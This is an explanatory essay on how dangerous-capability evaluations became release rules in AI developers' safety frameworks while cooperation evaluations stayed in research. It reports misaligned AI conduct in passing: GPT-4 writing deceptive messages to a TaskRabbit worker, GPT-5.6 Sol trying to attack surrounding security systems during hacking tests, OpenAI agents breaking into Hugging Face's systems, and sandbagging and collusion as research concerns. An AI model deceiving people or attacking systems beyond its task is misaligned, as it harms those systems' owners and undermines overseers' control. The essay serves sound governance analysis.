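# Why dangerous-capability evaluations entered AI developers' safety frameworks and cooperation evaluations did not

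## The two kinds of evaluation and what adoption means

Companies that build large AI models evaluate them before and after release. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could help a person cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems. Cooperation evaluations measure how a model deals with people or AI systems whose goals differ from its own, including whether it bargains, keeps its word, makes threats or escalates conflicts. Since 2023, the leading developers have included dangerous-capability evaluations in published safety frameworks that influence what they release and with what protections. Cooperation evaluations have no comparable role in those frameworks.

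### One test of each kind

A developer may want to know whether its new model would help a novice with a step towards a biological weapon, such as planning the laboratory work. Its testers recruit people with little training in biology and have one group plan with the model and another with only the other tools available. Experts then grade both groups' plans. The gap between the grades measures the model's uplift, which is how much it adds to what people can do with those other tools. Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen and how accurately it answered LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

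Uplift is measured against a baseline, and developers choose different ones. METR quotes OpenAI as measuring help to a novice against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind as measuring against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. The same model will show less uplift against a later baseline.

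A test of cooperation looks more like a game. In a simple design, two AI agents (models that act over many steps towards a goal) fish the same lake, and the testers tell each agent to earn as much as it can. The lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever the agents leave at the end of a season doubles by the next, up to 100 tonnes. The agents talk and agree to take 25 tonnes each per season, which leaves 50 tonnes to grow back to 100. If one agent instead takes 40 tonnes in the first season, 35 tonnes remain and grow to 70. If both agents then take 25, they leave 20, which grow to 40. The agreed catch of 50 tonnes is now larger than the stock, so the agents empty the lake two seasons after one of them took an extra 15 tonnes. Testers record whether each agent keeps to the agreement, how it responds when its partner does not, and how long the fish last.

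Fishing in the lake is a mixed-motive interaction, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both want fish next year, but each wants the larger share now. A cooperation evaluation tests how well a model reaches mutually beneficial outcomes with other agents whose goals differ from its own. A conflict evaluation is a cooperation evaluation that focuses on failures of cooperation, such as escalation, threats, sabotage of other agents or broken agreements.

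A result at the lake also means something different from a result in the weapons trial. The weapons trial is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Testers try to draw out the most the model can do, which they call elicitation. If it still fails, they have some reason to think it is safe in that respect, whatever its inclinations. The fishing agents can either stay within 25 tonnes or exceed it, and the test measures which they do. This is a propensity evaluation (some sources call it an alignment evaluation), which tests what a model tends to do when it could act otherwise. Tendencies can shift with the wording of the instructions, the partner or the stakes, so one honest season is weak evidence about the next. The two kinds of evaluation overlap somewhat, because finding a bargain that suits both sides takes skill, and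 cooperation evaluations measure some of that skill too.

### Five degrees of adoption

A developer can take up an evaluation without letting it decide anything. It helps to separate five degrees, in rising order of how much the result binds someone:

1. Published research: someone runs the test and prints the result, and nobody has to act on it.
2. A result in a release report: the developer includes the test in the safety document that accompanies a new model.
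3. A named risk in a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models.
4. A threshold that triggers safeguards: the framework fixes a level of ability at which the developer must add protections or hold the model back.
5. A legal duty: a law obliges the developer to assess the risk.

Dangerous-capability evaluations have reached all five. A recent example of a release report that includes them is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has a long section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, with threat modelling, assessments against Google's thresholds and tests by outside organisations. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the report is 217 pages long and that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds.

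In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Meeting that threshold triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

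A developer can also decide that it has met a threshold without relying on a test score. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this finding on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

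California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In the European Union, developers may sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to the extracts in METR's comparison, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may also include propensities.

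Cooperation evaluations are well established only in published research, some of it done by developers themselves, including Anthropic's multi-agent experiments. The EU Code mentions conflict between models but leaves signatories to define their own risk tiers. There is almost no record of developers' frameworks naming the risk or setting a threshold for it.

### Twelve frameworks in December 2025

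The best collected evidence for that is METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks that AI companies had published by December 2025. The table below combines what METR recorded about thresholds, conditions for stopping a release, and the threat models each company covers. A threat model is a stated path from a model's behaviour or ability to a specific harm.

| Developer | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Threat models covered |
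|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Yes | Yes | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research and development; cyber operations |
| OpenAI (version 2) | Yes | Yes | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Yes | Yes | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and development; misalignment |
| Magic | Yes | No | Cyberoffense; AI research and development; autonomous replication; biological weapons |
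| Naver | No | Yes | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Biological threats; offensive cybersecurity |
| Cohere | No | No | Malicious use, such as malware; harmful outputs, such as illegal discrimination |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy |
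| Amazon | Yes | Yes | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research and development |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Cyber offense; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |

Nine of the twelve companies have capability thresholds, and eight combine them with conditions for stopping a release. METR names biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research as the most common threat models. In the table, eleven companies cover biological or chemical weapons in some form, ten cover cyberattack (eleven if Cohere's coverage of malware is counted), and six cover automated AI research. Seven also commit to elicitation, so that tests do not understate what a model can do.

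No entry in METR's list is about conflict or cooperation between AI agents. The entries are headings, and a broad one such as Naver's "loss of control" could cover many details about how agents behave. But a developer that had set a threshold for, say, escalation between agents would have had a distinct threat model for it, and the list includes no such threat model.

### The three main frameworks since then

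Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all changed their rules, or begun to, since METR made its comparison.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. One covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical and biological weapons. Another covers models that can replace the few specialists needed to develop novel ones. A third covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, with enough access and capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The fourth covers automated research and development. Cyber operations, which METR had listed for the earlier version, have no threshold of their own, and radiological and nuclear weapons are no longer named.

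The rewrite also made the thresholds less binding. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. In early November 2026 the company was considering a further revision, meant to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

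OpenAI's list is the most stable. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Below these are research categories for risks OpenAI does not yet understand or cannot yet measure well. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and bypassing safety mechanisms as examples. In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Neither is a tracked category. The list may soon change, because OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging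 Face breach*, though the GPT-6 Cyber rating shows that the old levels were still in use in November.

Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026, and it was still the newest version in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Google now defines five critical levels. Three cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift, cyber uplift and harmful manipulation. The other two cover machine-learning research: one for a model that substantially speeds up AI progress, and one for a model that fully automates a research team's work. Google has also added two lower, "tracked" levels, one for CBRN attacks of significant but not severe scale and one for stealth and situational awareness. It had treated misalignment as exploratory, but now groups it with machine-learning research in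 a single domain.

None of these lists includes conflict or cooperation between agents either. METR's comparison covers the other nine companies only up to December 2025, and any of them may have changed its rules since.

With the 2026 revisions, at least one framework includes propensity evaluations, which weakens the explanation that frameworks have room only for tests of ability. Anthropic accepts evidence that models "lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users" as part of the case for safety under its misalignment threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses claims about both ability and propensity. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, which depends largely on how they tend to behave. Propensity evaluations entered the framework in connection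 with a particular fear, that a model would work against the people who build or use it.

Anthropic counts "fundamental destabilization of global systems" among its catastrophic risks. That might include two agents escalating a crisis between states, though two agents ruining a shared lake would fall far short. Anthropic has not set a threshold for conflict between agents.

### A difference of degree, with mostly inferred causes

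Dangerous-capability evaluations have not been fully adopted, and cooperation evaluations have not been entirely excluded. Three of the twelve frameworks METR covers have no capability thresholds, and only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six companies, including Mistral AI, that signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments but have not published a framework. Cooperation evaluations have a research literature, some attention inside the companies and a limited place in the EU Code, but there is no known case in which a bad result would oblige a developer to act.

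It is harder to establish why the frameworks lack cooperation evaluations, because developers have written very little about what they leave out. Their stated reasons for a narrow scope are general. Anthropic wants to keep its policy to the measures most central to the catastrophic risks it prioritises. Google confines its framework to severe risks from high-impact capabilities and leaves the rest to its broader AI Principles, as Rijo notes. Neither company mentions cooperation when giving these reasons, and readers can't tell from a published framework whether a company debated and rejected a risk or nobody there raised it. OpenAI has at least stated its criteria for including a risk, so outsiders can check whether conflict between agents meets them. The other proposed causes, including weak demand from governments and the difficulty of tracing harm to a single developer, are mostly inferred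 from what the companies did adopt.

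## How dangerous-capability evaluations became release rules

Outside testers were running dangerous-capability evaluations on large models before any developer had promised to act on the results. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave access to ARC Evals (now METR), then a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The team tested whether GPT-4 could self-proliferate, which means escaping the system it runs on, earning money (through online gig work or ransomware, say) and renting computers to run more AI systems. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes these early tests. In one of them, ARC used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. ARC also ran the self-proliferation evaluation on Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI and its red teamers, people who look for ways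 to make a model do harm, also tested GPT-4 on cyber operations and on buying certain chemicals.

Because the tests came before the release, OpenAI could have held the model back if they had gone badly. But it had not said in advance what result would make it do so.

### The proposal of May 2023

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to use the results of such tests in their decisions. They focused on extreme risks, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or political disruption as severe as a war between states. They proposed that developers run both dangerous-capability evaluations and propensity evaluations, which they called "alignment evaluations".

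"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Alignment evaluations would check, among other things, whether a model pursues its own long-term goals, seeks power, resists shutdown, or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems against human interests.

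In this scheme, a developer should first use the capability results to judge whether the model could cause extreme harm if someone misused it or if it were misaligned. If it could, the developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations before releasing it. Otherwise, much weaker controls and evidence are enough.

Some researchers expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build than capability evaluations, because a developer needs to know that a model will behave well across a wide range of settings. A model's statement that it doesn't mind being shut down, for example, reveals little about what it would do if it could prevent a shutdown. This difficulty probably helped capability evaluations enter the frameworks first, since some already existed and developers could draw conclusions from them without first working out how to evaluate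 alignment.

The paper recommended that a developer respond to a bad result by delaying or pausing training, or by changing or canceling the release. It also recommended that developers write an internal policy for responding to results, and suggested that they could tell other developers when a model passes a dangerous-capability threshold.

The paper only touches on conflict between AI agents. It lists collusion as a subject for alignment evaluations, and says that a released model may operate among many other agents, which is a reason to keep testing it after release. But it leaves "structural risks" out of scope. These depend especially heavily on how an AI system interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, and the paper says that evaluating a model reveals less about them. Two companies' agents escalating a dispute would fit partly under this heading, since the outcome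 depends on both agents and on the setting in which they meet.

### Three developers write rules

In September 2023, ARC Evals proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling" policies. In its policy, a developer would state what level of AI capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improved.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described the original as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain capability level, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Unlike the GPT-4 tests, the policy set the consequence before Anthropic knew the result. Anthropic hoped the policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards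 as a condition of launching a model, and that rivals would copy it. The policy defined the nearer safety levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which described how the company would track, evaluate and forecast catastrophic risks. Under the framework, OpenAI would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025).

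Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI developers, sixteen companies agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and put the necessary protections in place. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies by then, so the agreement publicly committed the other thirteen to what had been the practice of three rivals. METR compared the three policies and found that each set capability thresholds, required protections for a model's weights and its release once it approached a threshold, and gave conditions for halting if those protections fell short. Their threat models were also much the same.

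### How much the people explain

Developers, evaluators and governance researchers wrote the May 2023 paper. Of its 21 authors, ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, co-founder Jack Clark, at Anthropic. Two came from GovAI, one from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and one, Paul Christiano, from the Alignment Research Center. The other four gave university affiliations. The authors also thank the participants of two events in February 2023. Jade Leung, one of the OpenAI authors, co-organised one of these events, a workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations.

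All three developers had frameworks within a year of the paper. These contacts may have contributed, since people inside the companies already shared a vocabulary with the evaluators and ARC had tests to offer. But the companies may have let their staff work on the paper because they were already planning such policies, and the author list doesn't show whether the plans or the contacts came first.

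The author list is also a poor explanation for which evaluations developers adopted. The same people had proposed alignment evaluations, including one for collusion, yet the first frameworks built their thresholds around capabilities. Developers didn't adopt the whole capability list either. None of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025 lists political strategy, the item closest to cooperation because it includes planning among multiple actors. People who cared about conflict also took part. The paper's last author, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, had led an early research agenda on cooperation between AI systems and co-written the 2019 work on structural risks that the paper cites when setting those risks aside. I therefore put more weight on what the tests offered a developer than on who was in the discussions, though personal ties probably made adoption faster.

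Anthropic offers competition over reputation as a different explanation. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes how this might work. He asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This mechanism is plausible, but the account comes from Anthropic and reflects well on it. Google DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's, and ten Google DeepMind staff had called for internal policies before Anthropic published its own.

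### The rules in use

All three companies have since revised their frameworks, Anthropic most often, as the version list kept by Anthropic (2026) shows. The main versions up to May 2026 were these:

| Date | Document | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Ties safeguards to capability levels |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, beta version | Rates risks and limits releases by rating |
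| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | Third detailed framework, shortly before Seoul |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Allows six months between evaluations instead of three |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; splits the one for AI research |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Uses "High" and "Critical" levels; stops tracking persuasion |
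| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Exempts more kinds of insider threat from a security standard |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Drops the pledge to pause; adds Risk Reports |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Adds two lower "tracked" levels |
| April and May 2026 | Anthropic, versions 3.1 to 3.3 | Clarify or revise two thresholds; give the company's oversight trust a say in external reviews |
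| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Covers legal duties in California and the EU |

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance during the policy's first year and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to show the safety margin that the policy called for. It judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe, and it relaxed the rules on timing and margins. Outsiders could not check these judgements, but the written policy gave Anthropic a standard against which to report lapses.

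In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and changed which models it would release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for minimising them. Fortune emphasised that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. The first change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to a model's rating after protections and the new levels describe the ability itself, but the clause about rivals does loosen the rules. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, found the new version clearer about how evaluations and protections fit together, but objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that the protections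 work, so the framework committed the company to little.

The rules began to affect releases in 2025 because of biological risks. In May, Anthropic activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards for the first time. These included classifiers (smaller models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs) to block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons.

In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, OpenAI set out its own preparations, which included stronger safeguards, broader testing and extra security controls. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology. A model meets that threshold if it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but applied the safeguards as a precaution.

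Anthropic has described a similar approach, saying that it applied the safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. In these cases the developers still released the model, but with more safeguards, because the evaluations could no longer rule out the danger.

### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

This uncertainty was manageable while the safeguards were affordable. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had met its ASL-3 requirements at reasonable cost, but doubted that it could do the same at higher levels. The strictest security standard described by RAND, a US research institute, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND calls that standard "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it will require help from national security agencies.

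Anthropic had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. By its own account, the evidence turned out too ambiguous for that. Its models pass most of its quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and stronger models are out before such studies finish. Meanwhile, the US federal government was prioritizing competitiveness and growth.

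Version 3.0 therefore dropped the commitment to pause. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic instead promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though it would not be required to meet them. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

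GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place when it restructured its Responsible Scaling Policy. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any developer's promises. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, so the old pledge was much weaker than its wording suggested. Still, the timing supports the critics to some extent, because Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, where the pledge would have been hard to keep.

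### GPT-6 Astra

A threshold can still restrict a developer's work on a model, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that the unreleased model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to work on the model, and many tasks stopped until they met those rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

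OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September with more direct evidence than it had for ChatGPT agent. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also built an attack on a hardened browser that allowed commands to run on the underlying computer when the browser opened a file.

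OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and it restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported the restriction. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse every request, OpenAI relies on further layers of screening and monitoring.

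The release case included a propensity evaluation. OpenAI reasoned that a model this capable could cause severe cyber harm without a malicious user, by taking unauthorised actions. So it gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none.

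It is unclear how much of the delay the threshold caused, because a separate incident also gave OpenAI reason to delay. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterward. The rating is much more clearly the reason OpenAI monitored all Astra work with tools and limited who could use Astra's cyber functions.

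OpenAI made every judgement in this process itself, including whether its safeguards were good enough. There is some doubt about who inside the company does this work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

### From release to training

The Hugging Face break-in also exposed a gap in rules that focus on release, since the model responsible was unreleased and still being tested. On 18 August OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, which is meant to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement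 learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this, and it appears not to have published a finished version since.

In November OpenAI signed agreements letting four outside evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, examine this earlier stage. Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect such behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

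Anthropic's attention has moved the same way. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that a METR review of the company's internal data, published in early November, found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Later that month, after determining that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next models (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January 2027. It wanted time to protect model weights better and raise its alignment standards, and it said that no safety incident had prompted the decision, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Anthropic had given up its pledge to pause nine months earlier, and it can end this voluntary delay at its own discretion.

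Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed making the if-then rule common to the industry. Companies would agree on capability limits and demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed each one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would be based on several evaluations, mainly perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Safeguards would therefore depend on a model's general ability, whereas existing frameworks tie them to particular dangers such as weapons or hacking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture some kinds of improvement. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

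## How cooperation evaluations developed outside release decisions

Research on cooperation between AI systems had a published agenda more than two years before OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued that AI researchers had mostly worked on making individual systems intelligent and should also work on helping groups cooperate. Allan Dafoe was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford (now GovAI), and his seven co-authors worked at DeepMind.

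Dafoe co-wrote both the agenda and the May 2023 proposal for dangerous-capability evaluations. In the agenda, he and his colleagues thank three people who later co-wrote the proposal with him: Toby Shevlane, Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung. Ignorance of the idea therefore cannot fully explain why cooperation evaluations are absent from the frameworks.

### An agenda about joint welfare

Dafoe and colleagues defined Cooperative AI as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They identified four things cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms or legal systems. One of their examples is a self-driving car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver may make room, but only if the car commits to moving on rather than staying in that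 driver's lane. If the car can't make that commitment credibly, both it and the driver end up slightly worse off.

The agenda also discusses much larger problems, including pandemics, disarmament and nuclear war, with millions of lives at stake. It uses them to show how much the world could gain from better cooperation, not as the field's expected starting point. It recommends adding cooperation to a list of worthwhile research directions that already included safety, fairness and robustness, and defining the field precisely enough to keep it distinct from "aligned AI". That was probably good advice for founding a field, but it made cooperation a separate direction from safety, and the people who later wrote release rules were looking for dangers.

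Near its end, the agenda discusses dangers. Many skills that help an agent cooperate also help it coerce, since an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Dafoe and colleagues guessed that widespread gains in cooperative skill would still be good on balance, partly because gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They also asked whether researchers could build test environments for the "coercive disposition" of AI agents. Such tests would effectively be conflict evaluations, but they left the question open.

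### Melting Pot

DeepMind built a large set of tests the following year, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). The agents learn by trial and error from rewards in simple game worlds, and are not language models. In Clean Up, for instance, they earn rewards by picking berries, which stop growing if the nearby river gets too dirty. Some agent has to leave the berries to clean the river, but each earns more if another does it. In Commons Harvest, a patch of apples never regrows once the agents have picked the last one.

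Melting Pot mainly tests how agents cope with players they have never met. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the situation of a self-driving car company, which cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The agents first train in a game world, and the testers then put them in the same world with unfamiliar "background" players. There are more than 80 test scenarios, most with around eight players. In some, the testers fill every place with copies of a single agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

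The main score is the average reward of the agents under test. Because it leaves out the background players' rewards, agents can score well at those players' expense. Leibo and colleagues saw this and suggested, as a secondary measure, also recording the background players' rewards when assessing whether agents are suitable for practical use. The main score was for researchers comparing training methods, and the main finding was such a comparison. Agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own.

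DeepMind was running cooperation tests well before it had a safety framework. But the agents it tested were built for research, and no company was about to release one to the public. Melting Pot also left out language, so it would have needed considerable adaptation to test the chat models that followed.

### Testing language models before deployment

The first of these tests clearly designed with a release decision in mind appeared in March 2023, two months before the proposal by Shevlane and colleagues. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) argued that societies that are going to hand a large share of decisions to language models need ways to evaluate the models' propensity to solve cooperation problems "before they are deployed". Chan was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and the other two were at the Center on Long-Term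 Risk, a research organisation.

In their test, Chan and colleagues give a model short stories about two parties, ask it to choose what one party should do in each, and score how much probability it gives to each option. Each story has the structure of a standard game. In some, a person divides money or goods with someone else and can be generous, fair or stingy. In others, a person decides whether to reject a stingy offer, or how harshly to punish someone who broke an agreement. The rest are prisoner's dilemmas. In a typical version of that game, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

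Much of the researchers' work went into producing valid stories, which was surprisingly hard. They rejected 34 of the 80 prisoner's dilemmas that paid writers produced. They also had a GPT-3 model write 400 more, of which paid checkers rejected 264. When the researchers rechecked a sample of the prisoner's dilemmas, they disagreed with the checkers' majority in 85% of cases, so even the stories that passed were often doubtful. The final set has 786 stories across all the games.

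On these stories, the larger GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions tended to divide things equally, punish proportionately and cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Telling them that the parties would meet again made no significant difference, although a calculating player should take this into account. Telling the largest model to act as a game theorist made it much less cooperative.

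A developer could not have made much use of Chan and colleagues' work in 2023. They mostly declined to judge what a model ought to do in their scenarios, and they wrote that a real evaluation would need much more work to identify the relevant kinds of conflict. ARC's self-proliferation tests of GPT-4 were also rough, but a developer could recognize a bad result without settling a question of game theory.

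Later tests moved from single choices to longer interactions. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which a society of language-model agents has to manage a common resource without exhausting it, much like the fishing agents at the lake. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports that asking the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource more sustainable. The later studies described below draw on GovSim, for example for prompts that encourage cooperation.

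The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, placed language models in social dilemmas described in ordinary language. It shifted attention from agents trained in game worlds to language models, but it was a competition between researchers, unconnected to any model's release.

### Three ways for groups of agents to fail

By 2025 the field had a common vocabulary for what can go wrong. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by more than 40 authors for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort failures by what the agents want and what people want from them:

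- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate. This class includes social dilemmas such as the shared lake, military confrontations, and coercion and extortion.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high in a market.

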